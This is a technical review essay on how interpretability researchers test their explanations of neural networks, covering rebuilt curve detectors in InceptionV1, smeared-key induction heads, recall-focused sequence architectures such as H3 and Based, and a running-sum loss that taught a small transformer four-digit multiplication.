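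The symmetry also made it practical to write the weights by hand. In his talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah described the result as a "clean room reimplementation" of hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors. A small Python program filled in all the weights, without any training.

In software, "clean room" usually means that the people writing the copy have not seen the original. Olah had done much of the early work on how InceptionV1 builds curves, so here the term can only mean that the program didn't copy the trained weights. This weakens the test a little, because someone who can compare the copy with the original can keep adjusting it until the two look alike, which makes the match less of a prediction.

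The team compared the natural and hand-written detectors by recording their responses to drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hand-written detectors "approximate the natural ones" across this range. *Zoom In* had made the slightly stronger claim that the hand-set weights "significantly mimic" the originals. Neither phrase specifies how much of the natural neurons' variation the hand-written ones reproduce.

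The natural detectors respond to a curve almost regardless of its brightness, colour or texture, and respond slightly more strongly when the colours on its two sides differ. The hand-written detectors lacked this robustness to colour and texture. So the rebuild covers how the network handles shape, but leaves out whatever lets it find the same shape in fur, foliage or a badly lit photograph. That is a large omission, because the network is meant to classify photographs, and curves are much harder to detect in natural images than in drawings.

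The account doesn't fully explain some other behaviours of the natural neurons. They respond a little to short lines that stick out at right angles from the curve, like the teeth of a comb. The team considered several reasons, including that wheels and clock faces have such lines and that the response is a by-product of a convenient way to build the detector, but didn't clearly favour any of them. A barely visible change in a drawn curve can also shift the natural neurons' response by several standard deviations, and a copy could match the broad pattern of responses without sharing this weakness.

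### A sufficient algorithm and the algorithm in use

The rebuild tests two claims and supports one much better than the other. It is convincing evidence that edges, lines and tangents are enough to detect curves, because 50,000 weights written from a mistaken recipe would be very unlikely to produce a family of neurons that each detect curves at a different orientation.

The other claim is that InceptionV1 detects curves in this way. Had it been false, the hand-written network would still have detected curves, since it doesn't contain any part of InceptionV1. The match in responses adds something, because a detector built on other principles might fall off differently with radius or angle. But different mechanisms can give the same responses to a limited set of drawings. If the invented arch detector loses its two negative weights, it gives exactly the same answers for every clean shape:

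| Image | With negative weights | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Arch | 2 | 2 |
| Cup | 0 | 0 |
| Straight line at any of the three slopes | 0 | 0 |
| Texture with lines of every slope everywhere | 0 | 2 |

A researcher who tested a network only on drawings could not tell which version it used. The two versions respond differently to texture, and the hand-written network also responded differently to texture than the natural one did. The clean drawings were therefore an easy test, though this doesn't mean that the team got the inhibition wrong.

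Similar response profiles also appear in networks with a different design. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes curve detectors in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and plots their responses to drawn curves by angle, much as the Distill team did. An orientation-tuned response is therefore weak evidence of the mechanism that produces it.

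The main evidence that InceptionV1 uses the algorithm is its trained weights, which contain the tangent pattern. The rebuild shows that such a pattern can detect curves, and the two findings together are much stronger evidence than either alone. They don't establish how much anything other than this pattern contributes. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of a second cause of firing, but they acknowledged "many smaller weights we don't understand the role of".

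Small weights can add up. Suppose a neuron has 25 weights of 1 and 2,500 weights of 0.02, and every input is 1. The large weights contribute 25. If the small ones have random signs, their total will typically be about √2500 × 0.02 = 1 in either direction, which is small enough to ignore. If they all have the same sign, they contribute 50, twice as much as the large weights that the researcher understood.

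Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, raised this objection against the Distill team's circuit diagrams and asked what justifies leaving out the other connections. They score each connection between two neurons by its estimated effect on a chosen neuron, delete the low-scoring connections without retraining, and check how well the neuron's responses to 2,000 photographs correlate with the original ones. They tested this on 60 neurons in each of several networks, including InceptionV1. Choosing connections by estimated effect worked better than choosing them by the size of their weights, so identifying a circuit by its largest weights can miss important connections.

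Some neurons responded much as before after losing most of their connections. One in AlexNet, an older classifier, kept only 13 of its 12,864 connections, and its responses stayed highly correlated with the original ones. Other neurons degraded quickly, so researchers have to check each case. Hamblin and colleagues also analyzed an AlexNet neuron that detects circles. It used the same circuit for arcs of different sizes at the same angle, but the connections it needed for arcs at two different angles overlapped by less than 10%. This fits the idea that networks build curves separately for each orientation, though the evidence comes from a different network and a different kind of neuron.

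Pruning and rebuilding complement each other. The pruned circuit consists of InceptionV1's own weights, which a person may not understand, while Olah understood every weight in the hand-written network, none of which came from InceptionV1.

### Putting the copy into the original

One way to combine the two is to replace InceptionV1's natural curve detectors with the hand-written ones. Later layers use the curve detectors to build detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes. If those later detectors still work on photographs with the hand-written neurons as input, the copy supplies what the rest of the network requires. A researcher could score the result like circuit faithfulness, by ablating the natural curve detectors and measuring what share of the lost performance the copy recovers.

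The responses of the circle and spiral detectors would be a more sensitive measure of the copy than the network's accuracy. InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, and removing ten of them may hardly change its accuracy. If the loss were only 0.2 percentage points, an error of 0.1 points in measuring the copy's accuracy would shift the recovered share by 50 percentage points. A useful control would be a copy with its orientations shuffled, which still detects curves, but at the wrong orientations.

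Even a perfect score would show only that the copy has the right output, not that InceptionV1 computes it from lines. To test this, a researcher could replace only the line detectors and keep the trained curve detectors that take their output as input. If the trained curve detectors still respond well to curves, the account is probably right about what passes between those layers. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the outputs of the hand-written line detectors might just be on the wrong scale.

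It is doubtful whether anyone has replaced the network's curve detectors with the hand-coded ones. Neel Nanda, in *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in interpretability, writes that the team inserted the hand-coded neurons and mostly recovered the original performance. But *Zoom In*, Olah's talk and the summary of *Curve Circuits* describe only a reimplementation and a resemblance between the two sets of neurons. Nanda warns that the list may contain errors, since image models are outside Nanda's speciality, and the list itself treats how much performance hand-coded detectors can recover as an open problem. It also proposes applying causal scrubbing to the curve circuit, which Nanda expects to be difficult because precisely controlled images are hard to make.

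The team did intervene in the trained network when studying a different circuit. Olah reports that removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks made InceptionV1 misclassify animals that face right. This ablation supports a claim about what that neuron is for, but not about how the network builds it.

### Missing detectors and a single curve

Later researchers have mostly revised the list of parts. At some orientations, none of the ten natural detectors responds strongly. The Distill team had noticed these gaps and suggested that "double curve" neurons, which respond to two very different orientations, help to fill them.

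Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for the missing orientations among the features of sparse autoencoders. Some features matched the known neurons, and others responded to curves at the missing orientations. One double curve neuron split mainly into two single-curve features and a remaining double-curve feature, which shrank as Gorton made the autoencoder's features sparser. Gorton calls this a very early report and offers the results as examples, not a systematic survey.

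If Gorton is right, the network represents more orientations than its ten dedicated neurons suggest, and a copy of those neurons reproduces only part of how it represents curves. The finding also allows a stricter engineering test of Olah's recipe, which should produce a detector for any angle, including angles that none of the ten neurons covers. Someone could use the recipe to write the weights for one of those angles and compare them with the weights that feed Gorton's feature there. The team worked out the recipe from the dedicated neurons, so a match would show that it can predict weights it wasn't derived from.

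Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, a paper that has Cammarata among its authors, go further and argue that neurons and autoencoder features both break up what is really a single object. They decomposed the layer's activity into blocks of up to 16 directions each, instead of single directions. One block stayed active for curves at every orientation. As they turned a drawn curve through a full circle, the block's contribution traced a closed loop, which they described as a sum of waves in the angle θ:

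m(θ) = Σₖ (aₖ cos kθ + bₖ sin kθ)

Here aₖ and bₖ are vectors. The first three waves accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The k = 1 wave distinguishes all orientations, the k = 2 wave repeats every 180°, and the k = 3 wave repeats every 120°.

A neuron can get a narrow response by adding such waves together. Alone, cos θ is positive up to 90° on either side of its peak, while the sum cos θ + cos 2θ + cos 3θ is positive up to 45° on either side and close to zero or negative everywhere else. On this view, the ten neurons give ten readings of one continuous quantity. Fel and colleagues also suggest that curve neurons which respond again at the opposite orientation are responding to the second wave, cos 2θ.

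This changes the account of what the neurons represent but has little bearing on how the network builds them. The activations of ten rotated copies of one detector would also trace a closed loop as a curve turns, and so would those of Olah's hand-written detectors. The loop is therefore compatible with a network that builds lines from edges and curves from lines, but also with any other construction that has the same symmetry.

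## Induction heads and the one-layer model altered to form them

Olah's rebuild left InceptionV1's design and training unchanged. In 2022 a team at Anthropic, an AI company, tested an explanation of language models by changing a model's design before training it. The explanation concerned induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. An ordinary transformer needs at least two layers to form them. The team altered a one-layer model so that it could form them too, and predicted that it would get better at learning from earlier text.

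### How two heads complete a repeated sequence

Suppose a text contains the tokens "x A B y z A". If the text is repeating itself, the next token will be B. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two attention heads in different layers predict it:

1. A head in an earlier layer attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token into the residual stream. The position holding B now also carries the information that A came just before.
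2. The induction head, in a later layer, makes its query from the current token, A, and its keys from what the first head copied. The best match is at B, so the head attends there and raises the logit of B.

This works for any A and B, including random tokens that never appeared together in training.

A one-layer model has no earlier layer in which to carry out the first step. A head's score for B depends on the query made from the final A and the key made from B's vector, which contains nothing about B's neighbours. Apart from any effect of position, B would therefore get the same score in "x A y B z A", where the right answer is y. A head can use positions to look back a fixed distance, but repeats can occur at any distance. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) states that B and the second A "initially have no shared information".

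Some models get the same result in another way. Olsson and colleagues saw signs that in GPT-2 the earlier head finds the previous A and copies its position, and the induction head then attends to the next position. Because weights are much harder to analyze in large models with MLP layers, they define induction heads by behaviour, as heads that, in a repeated random sequence, attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raise its logit.

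### The smeared key

The two-layer design matters here only because the key at B has to depend on the token before B. Olsson and colleagues supplied this directly, by mixing each key with the previous one:

new kⱼ = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

Here kⱼ is the key at position j, and α is a number learned separately for each head. The function σ turns α into a fraction between 0 and 1. The head is ordinary when the fraction is 1, and every position uses the previous token's key when it is 0. The values stay unmixed, so a head that finds B through A's key still copies B.

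In a hypothetical example of this effect, a head's query for A scores 10 against A's key and 0 against every other key. On "x A B y z A", the head's attention weight on B depends on the mixture as follows.

| Share of the current token's key, σ(α) | Score at B | Attention weight on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary head) | 0 | less than 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 8 | 99% |
| 0 | 10 | more than 99.9% |

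At 0.5, both copies of A also score 5, so the head splits its attention three ways. Training therefore has to move α towards the previous token before the head becomes useful for induction.

### What happened to the training bump

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In ordinary models with two or more layers, this difference grew abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the loss briefly fell faster, which produced a visible bump in the loss curve. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

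If induction heads cause the improvement, a one-layer model with smeared keys should show it too, and deeper models might show it sooner. If induction heads are only one of several major causes, part of the improvement might come early and the rest at the usual time.

The one-layer model with smeared keys went through the abrupt change, and its in-context learning improved. An ordinary one-layer model trained the same way did not go through the change. With two layers, both versions did, but the one with smeared keys did so earlier. The paper's main text extends this result to "two-layer and larger" models, although the paper lists only one-layer and two-layer models with smeared keys.

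Olsson and colleagues had raised a rival explanation, that the bump might mark the point at which a model learns to combine its layers in general. Learning this would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible at once. But it cannot explain the one-layer model's improvement, because that model has no second attention layer to combine with the first.

Another explanation is still possible, because a smeared key lets a head respond to pairs of neighbouring tokens, which could be useful for more than induction. For example, a head could treat "York" differently after "New". Comparison with the ordinary one-layer model cannot rule this out, because that model lacks everything that smearing provides. A better control would mix each key with the key two places back. That model would have as many parameters as the smeared one and could also respond to pairs of tokens, but a match on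 A would lead it to the token after B instead of to B. If its in-context learning improved just as much, induction would not be the reason.

The evidence is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues rate the smeared-key result as medium evidence for small models and weak evidence for large ones. Their best causal evidence comes from small attention-only models, where ablating induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. They had no such ablations for their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. For those, they relied mainly on induction heads and in-context learning appearing together, and they had saved only about 15 snapshots of each model's training. In the largest model, a head that copied random sequences also attended to matching words across translations of a sentence. This makes it plausible that induction heads do more than literal copying, but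 doesn't show how much of the model's in-context learning they account for.

### Holding parts of the circuit fixed during training

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause of the abrupt change. They trained two-layer attention-only models on short sequences. Each sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each with a label, and then one of the characters again, which the model had to label. The labels changed from sequence to sequence, so memorizing them didn't help. At first the model guessed between the two labels it had just seen, and was right half the time. Then its accuracy rose suddenly to 99.99%.

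Singh and colleagues repeated the training while clamping parts of the computation (holding them at their correct values from the start). If the remaining circuit still improved abruptly, it must contain multiple parts that training has to develop together.

- When they made one first-layer head attend to the previous token, the change was still abrupt and looked much as before.
- When they supplied everything the first layer contributes, the change took about 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000, but it was still abrupt.
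- When they supplied everything except the final copying of the label, the loss fell smoothly.

They concluded that the jump comes from three parts developing together: passing the previous token forward, matching the query to the right key, and copying the label to the output. Smearing the keys roughly replaces the first part and leaves the other two to develop together, so a one-layer model with smeared keys should still improve abruptly, as it did.

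Like the backup heads in GPT-2 Small, the induction heads could stand in for one another. Removing the strongest lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, and with that head as the only induction head left, accuracy was still about 98%.

Muşat and colleagues proved that in a simplified two-layer transformer, starting with all weights at zero, training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways. Only three of these became large, and together they form an induction head. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another matches the query to that item, and the third outputs the label. When the researchers retrained the model with only these three free to change, the induction head emerged slightly sooner. The other 16 were therefore unnecessary in this setup, where copying alone could solve the task and the researchers had chosen an architecture that was easy to analyze.

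### Few-shot learning and function-vector heads

In-context learning also commonly means few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives several examples of a task, such as countries paired with their capitals, and the model has to answer a new case. Copying can't supply a capital that the prompt never mentions.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function-vector head's output represents the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Adding this output while a model processes a prompt with scrambled examples can make it perform the task anyway. In seven models, the top 2% of heads of each kind did not overlap, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. But heads that scored high as one kind also tended to score fairly high as the other,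 so removing induction heads could also remove some of the function-vector mechanism.

Yin and Steinhardt separated the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads by removing each kind while keeping the strongest heads of the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads did much more damage. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in loss between early and late tokens, removing induction heads did more damage in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models grew. These findings can both be right because they concern different abilities, so a smeared-key model's improvement on the loss measure does not show that it is better at few-shot tasks.

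Induction heads may still help a model form function-vector heads. In seven models whose training Yin and Steinhardt could follow, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had first behaved like induction heads, but none changed from function-vector heads to induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that the simpler induction mechanism makes the more complex one easier to learn. Smeared keys could be used to test this by making induction heads form sooner. If the conjecture is right, function-vector heads should then form sooner too.

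Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Induction Heads* that a transformer can still use part of the induction mechanism when copying alone can't give the answer. They trained a small transformer to work out which of three tasks its examples came from. Accuracy rose in three stages, to 30–40%, about 75% and then 100%. In the last stage, the first layer joined each example to its label, much as the first of the two induction steps does, and the second layer used these pairs to infer the task.

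Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, ran an engineering test by changing the training data. Early in training, they mixed in passages of 20 random tokens repeated once, so that a model could predict the repeat only by induction. They trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, each with the same training compute as a comparison model trained only on natural text. In the two smaller sizes, induction heads appeared in earlier layers than they otherwise would. But few-shot performance did not reliably improve. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text had the earlier and stronger induction heads, and did best on simple tasks such as capitalizing a word.

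Sabry and Belz then removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. At the largest model size, this lowered the natural-text model's score on the simple tasks by 19.5%, compared with 14.5% for the model that had seen the repeated passages. Removing random heads lowered the scores by 4.0% and 2.6%. They take this to mean that the extra passages produced more redundant induction heads, which contributed less to the model's performance. The figures are noisy, though. In the smallest natural-text model, removing random heads raised the score by 17%. The passages also displaced some natural text, which may have hurt the models in other ways. The failure is evidence against the simple idea that encouraging induction improves few-shot learning, but it is weaker evidence about whether ordinary models use induction heads.

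In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue for studying how models develop during training. They still call induction heads a success story, but add that later work has complicated the link to in-context learning, because models appear to rely less on these heads as they store tasks in their weights.

### H3 and the recall test

While researchers debated what induction heads do in transformers, others used the same idea to design alternatives to attention. Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so its cost grows with the square of the text's length. A state-space layer is cheaper because it carries a state of fixed size through the text:

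xᵢ = A xᵢ₋₁ + B uᵢ

yᵢ = C xᵢ + D uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the input at position i, xᵢ is the state and yᵢ is the output. The matrices A, B, C and D are the same for every token. Early models of this kind did worse than transformers on language.

Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, looked for the reason with two small tests based on Olsson and colleagues' work. In one, the model had to recall the token that followed a special marker. In the other, called associative recall, it saw pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3" and had to give the number for one of the letters. Existing state-space models did poorly, so Fu and colleagues designed a layer called H3 to pass both tests:

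output = Q ⊙ SSM₂(SSM₁(K) ⊙ V)

Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and ⊙ multiplies them number by number. SSM₁ is a state-space layer that shifts recent keys forward, so at the 2 in "a 2", the model can multiply the key of a by the value of 2. SSM₂ stores the product for the rest of the text. When a appears again, its query retrieves the 2. Like a smeared key, the shift makes the previous token's key available at the current position.

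The table shows how the models did on the two tests and on web text. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so lower is better. Guessing would score 5% on the marker test and 25% on associative recall.

| Model | Marker test | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
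| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

H3 closed most of the gap to the transformer, as expected if the older models lacked recall. However, Gated State Spaces did worse than S4D on both tests and slightly better on text, so the tests did not capture everything that matters. In versions that Fu and colleagues built with two attention layers, H3 reached 19.6 and Gated State Spaces 19.8, both better than the transformer. The attention layers removed nearly all of the difference between the two designs. This is evidence that something attention provides is important, but not that H3's particular way of providing it is.

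None of this tests whether transformers use induction heads. Recall helps predict text however a transformer does it, so H3 could have worked even if Olsson and colleagues had been wrong about the mechanism.

### Zoology's estimate of the recall gap

A year later, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) found in *Zoology* that H3 and similar models were still poor at recall in real text. They compared attention with gated convolutions, a family that includes H3 and mixes tokens mostly through fixed filters. To find words a model could predict by recall, they looked for pairs of neighbouring tokens that were rare in the training data but repeated within a text. For example, if "Hakuna Matata" appears twice, a model could predict the second "Matata" by recalling the first.

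Such tokens made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the gap on average. The calculation weights the difference in loss on these tokens by how common they are. For example, a loss 0.9 higher on 6.4% of tokens would add about 0.058 to a model's average loss, which would be about 82% of a total gap of 0.07. At around 360 million parameters, the share was 66% for H3 and 98% for Hyena, another gated convolution. On recall tokens, an attention model with 70 million parameters beat a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

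H3 had passed the earlier tests because they were too easy. Each required only one recall, always at the end, from a vocabulary of at most 20 tokens. Real text may require many recalls at different distances, from a vocabulary of thousands. A fixed filter can only retrieve from set distances, whereas attention can vary the distance each time. Arora and colleagues proved that gated convolutions must become wider as the text grows to solve a harder test with several queries, while attention can solve it without becoming wider.

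The 82% figure comes from dividing up the loss, and doesn't by itself show that better recall would close the gap. Arora and colleagues therefore added attention to a gated convolution only where a pair of tokens was repeated, in fewer than 10% of its layers, and the resulting model outperformed the transformer. In their best summary figure for such hybrids, the added attention closed 97.4% of the gap. This is a sharper test than H3 because the change acts directly on the tokens identified in the diagnosis. Adding the same amount of attention at random positions would show how much of the benefit depends on choosing those tokens.

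### Based and the cost of memory

A model that may have to give the value for any of 1,000 keys, each with 64 possible values, must store at least 6,000 bits. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024), in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, proved more generally that the memory a model needs for the harder recall test grows at least in proportion to the length of the text. Their architecture, Based, lets the designer choose how much memory to use. It combines ordinary attention over the last 64 or so tokens with linear attention, an approximation that needs less computation and compresses the whole text into a fixed-size state. The researchers suspect that the short window handles the precise comparison of neighbouring tokens and linear attention handles the long-range lookup, much as the two heads in induction divide the task.

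They compared Based with a transformer and with Mamba, a state-space model whose updates depend on the input. All three had about 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on the same 10 billion tokens.

| Model | Perplexity | Recall: FDA documents | Recall: SWDE web pages | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 7.26 | 73.2% | 42.0% | 47.6% |
| Based | 7.43 | 24.4% | 30.8% | 46.7% |
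| Mamba | 7.48 | 12.9% | 25.9% | 46.8% |

Based beat Mamba on the recall tasks but not on common-sense questions, whose short texts require little recall. An improvement confined to the predicted tasks is better evidence for the design's rationale than a general one would be. However, the improvement was not consistent across sizes, as Based did worse than Mamba on the web pages when it had about 360 million parameters. Even the larger version remained far behind the transformer on the FDA documents, though it generated text about 24 times as fast.

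By 2025, designers had replaced H3's fixed shift with Mamba's approach. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey, describes H3 as the last and most successful attempt to make a state-space layer respond to content while its updates stayed the same for every token. Induction remained in use. Sabry and Belz cite a 2025 design by Zisman and colleagues that builds induction heads into agents that learn from context, to make their training more stable and reduce the data they need. It is less clear how far the language models of 2025 and 2026 were designed around recall.

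## A training loss that taught a small transformer to multiply

Researchers can also test an explanation by changing the training loss, rather than the architecture as with smeared keys. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) compared two small transformers with the same architecture, one that had learned to multiply four-digit numbers and one that had failed. They concluded that the failing model never learned to combine all the digits that the middle of the answer depends on. To check this, they added a term to the training loss that rewarded the model for combining those digits, and the model learned to multiply.

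Both models had to write the answer without intermediate steps. The strongest large models no longer have trouble with products of this size. *Sketchpad* (2026) reports a comparison in which GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 of 220 long sums and products right, including every product of numbers with up to 20 digits. The small models are still useful for studying why training can fail to find a solution that the architecture allows.

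### The running sum

Let a₀ be the units digit of the first number, a₁ its tens digit and so on, and let b₀, b₁ and so on be the digits of the second. In long multiplication, column k of the answer collects every product aᵢbⱼ for which i + j = k, plus the carry from the column before. This total is the running sum:

ĉₖ = (sum of aᵢbⱼ over all pairs with i + j = k) + rₖ₋₁

The last digit of ĉₖ goes into the answer, and the digits in front of it form the next carry, rₖ. For 47 × 58, the calculation is:

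| Column | Products | Carry in | Running sum | Answer digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 × 8 = 56 | 0 | 56 | 6 | 5 |
| 1 | 7 × 5 + 4 × 8 = 67 | 5 | 72 | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 × 5 = 20 | 7 | 27 | 7 | 2 |

The final carry becomes the leading digit, which gives 2726.

With four-digit numbers, column 3 contains four products, and the carry into it depends on six more. That column's answer digit therefore depends on all eight input digits, some of them far apart in the text. Bai and colleagues call such links long-range dependencies. The running sum is useful because the model can get both the current digit and the next carry from this one number.

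### How the successful model differed

Both models had two layers with four attention heads each and learned from the same 80,800 problems. Each number's digits were written in reverse order, so the model could start with the units digit, as a person would. With ordinary training, the model got about 81% of individual digits right but only about 1% of whole products. It soon learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the hundreds digit, but never the four in between. Longer training didn't help, and a model with 12 layers and eight heads did just as badly.

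Bai and colleagues trained the successful model with a method from Deng, Choi and Shieber's *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024). At first, each training example included the working before the answer. For 12 × 34, the working would be 48, 360 and their sum, 408. With every pass through the data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the problem and the answer were left. After 13 passes, the model got 100% of the test problems right.

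To find out which digits each model used, Bai and colleagues changed one input digit at a time and measured how the logits of the answer digits shifted. In the successful model, the shifts followed the dependencies in the arithmetic, but the failing model lacked some links between earlier input digits and the middle of the answer. The researchers also trained linear probes to read the running sum between the second layer's attention heads and its MLP. The probes were much more accurate on the successful model.

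The attention patterns suggested how the successful model combines the products. The hundreds digit, for example, depends on a₂b₀, a₁b₁, a₀b₂ and a carry. At the position of b₀, two first-layer heads attend to a₂ and b₀. At the position of b₂, one head attends to a₁ and b₁, and another to a₀ and b₂. When the model is about to write the hundreds digit, second-layer heads attend to these two positions and a third, where the first layer has gathered the pairs that matter most for the carry. Bai and colleagues describe this as caching partial products and retrieving them later.

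An attention head can only average vectors, so it stores a blend of two digits' vectors, which an MLP layer must then turn into a product. Bai and colleagues also described the geometry of these blends and found that the model represents digits as combinations of waves. Their account of the attention is based on patterns averaged over 1,000 problems. They didn't ablate the heads or patch their outputs, so they had no direct evidence that the model needs this arrangement.

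### The added loss

The probes had found no accurate running sum in the failing model's second layer, so Bai and colleagues trained the model to compute one there. They took two of the second layer's heads and gave each a vector w, which converts the head's output at an answer position into a single number, z. The new loss was

L = L(next token) + λ × average of (zₖ − ĉₖ)²

The average covers both heads and all eight answer digits, and λ sets the weight of the extra term. In the 47 × 58 example, the running sum in column 1 is 72, so a head whose output there converts to 70 has a squared error of 4. The model doesn't use z to produce the answer, so the extra term can help only by changing what the rest of the model learns.

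With this loss, the two-layer model reached 99% accuracy without being shown any working. It again learned the outer digits first, but this time it went on to learn the middle ones. The added loss left the architecture unchanged, so the same two layers could do the task all along, and ordinary training had failed to find the solution. The University of Chicago's *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication?*, an article about the study, is therefore wrong to attribute the original failure to the lack of an architecture that can store and retrieve intermediate results.

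Bai and colleagues then checked whether the new model multiplied in the same way as the one trained on disappearing steps. The two mechanisms match only in part. The new model's first-layer heads also attended to pairs of digits, but one second-layer head attended to all the digits needed for the current column at once, a pattern the researchers had not described in the earlier model.

### What the success supports

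The running sum follows from the arithmetic, so anyone who knows long multiplication could have proposed this loss without looking inside a network. The probes may have helped in choosing the second layer, but a two-layer model has few other places to attach a loss. The loss would probably have worked just as well if the successful model had stored its products or represented digits differently. Its success is therefore weak evidence about the attention patterns and almost no evidence about the geometry, which Bai and colleagues did not compare between the two models.

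Testing the attention account would require a change based on it. Researchers could fix the first-layer heads on the digit pairs seen in the successful model, as Singh and colleagues clamped parts of the induction circuit, and train the rest of the model normally. If the model then learned to multiply, the hard part was probably finding those pairs. As a control, they could fix the heads on the same pairs but at different positions to see whether the arrangement matters.

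The success is better evidence for the broader diagnosis that ordinary training does not get the model to combine the digits it needs. Other work also suggests that adding up the products is harder than computing them. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), a tiny transformer wrote out the partial products of 983 × 43 correctly, but then had to add six numbers in one step and answered 43,992 instead of 42,269. Models trained to work this way scored 0.0% on multi-digit multiplication.

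Even so, the running-sum loss might work because it gives partial credit, which has little to do with distance. Suppose a column's total is the sum of four products of random digits. A model that uses one of the eight digits can guess the total a little better than a model that uses none, and every further digit helps. Adding the eight digits and rescaling the result, without multiplying any of them together, accounts for 83% of the variance in the total.

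The answer contains only the last digit of the running sum, and knowing one input digit barely helps predict it. Learning that one of the eight digits is even raises the chance that the column's total is even from 53% to only 56%. The model therefore has no easy way to start learning the middle digits under ordinary training, but has many with the added loss.

Bai and colleagues report no control that would separate the effect of partial credit from that of distance. An extra loss could train the model to predict the plain sum of the digits that each column depends on. The model would have to look at the same distant digits, but it would learn nothing about their products. If this loss worked as well as the running-sum loss, the difficulty was reaching the digits. If it failed, the model also needed help combining them.

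### Distance or a missing signal

Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, found signs that models do need such first steps. They trained small transformers to add four numbers of up to three digits. They proved that, with random inputs, no single input digit gives any information about a lower digit of the answer unless the carry from that answer digit's column into the next is taken into account. The models learned the highest digit first and then the lower ones in turn. When the researchers left the highest digit out of the loss, the model never learned the other three and stayed near chance.

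Zhao and colleagues also trained models to multiply a number of up to 40 digits by a single digit. These models learned the outer digits of the answer first and the middle digits last, as Bai and colleagues' models did, even though each column contained at most one product. Learning the middle digits last is therefore weak evidence that they are hard because they depend on many distant digits.

A theoretical paper, *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026), gives a related reason why gradually removing the intermediate steps succeeds. It studies parity, in which a model must report whether an odd number of certain bits are 1. No single bit gives any information about the answer. Training in stages lets the model learn one level of the calculation at a time, so each stage has a usable training signal.

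The dispute over distance is sharpest in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026), which argues that the study by Bai and colleagues, among others, made the wrong diagnosis. Wei attributes long-range dependency to the way researchers lay out the problem and the architecture they choose. On a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters, applied repeatedly to the grid, learned the rule from binary numbers of up to 6 bits. It then made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 bits.

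This network's starting grid already contained every partial product, and its training data gave the correct next step, which is more guidance than a running sum provides. Transformers given the same help learned the single step perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it on larger grids. Wei also accepts that the long-range dependency is real for a transformer that reads a line of digits, which is the case Bai and colleagues studied. Wei's result is a good objection to calling multiplication inherently long-range, but it doesn't explain why the two-layer model failed.

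### Other ways to fix the failure

If partial credit matters, easier training examples should also help. Two years before the running-sum loss, Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, trained a 12-layer model the size of GPT-2 Small to multiply numbers of one to five digits. The model got 8% of four-digit products right in plain format. Reversing the answer's digits raised this to 28%, and padding the numbers with zeros to equal length instead raised it to 73%. With both changes, the model got essentially all of them right.

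Bai and colleagues trained their own 12-layer model on numbers with reversed digits, and it still failed. They used Deng and colleagues' task, which contains only full-length numbers, so the model had no shorter problems to start from. The training also differed in other ways, such as the number of examples, so the lack of shorter problems may not fully explain the failure. But the failure clearly resulted from this way of training, not from a limit on what 12-layer transformers can learn.

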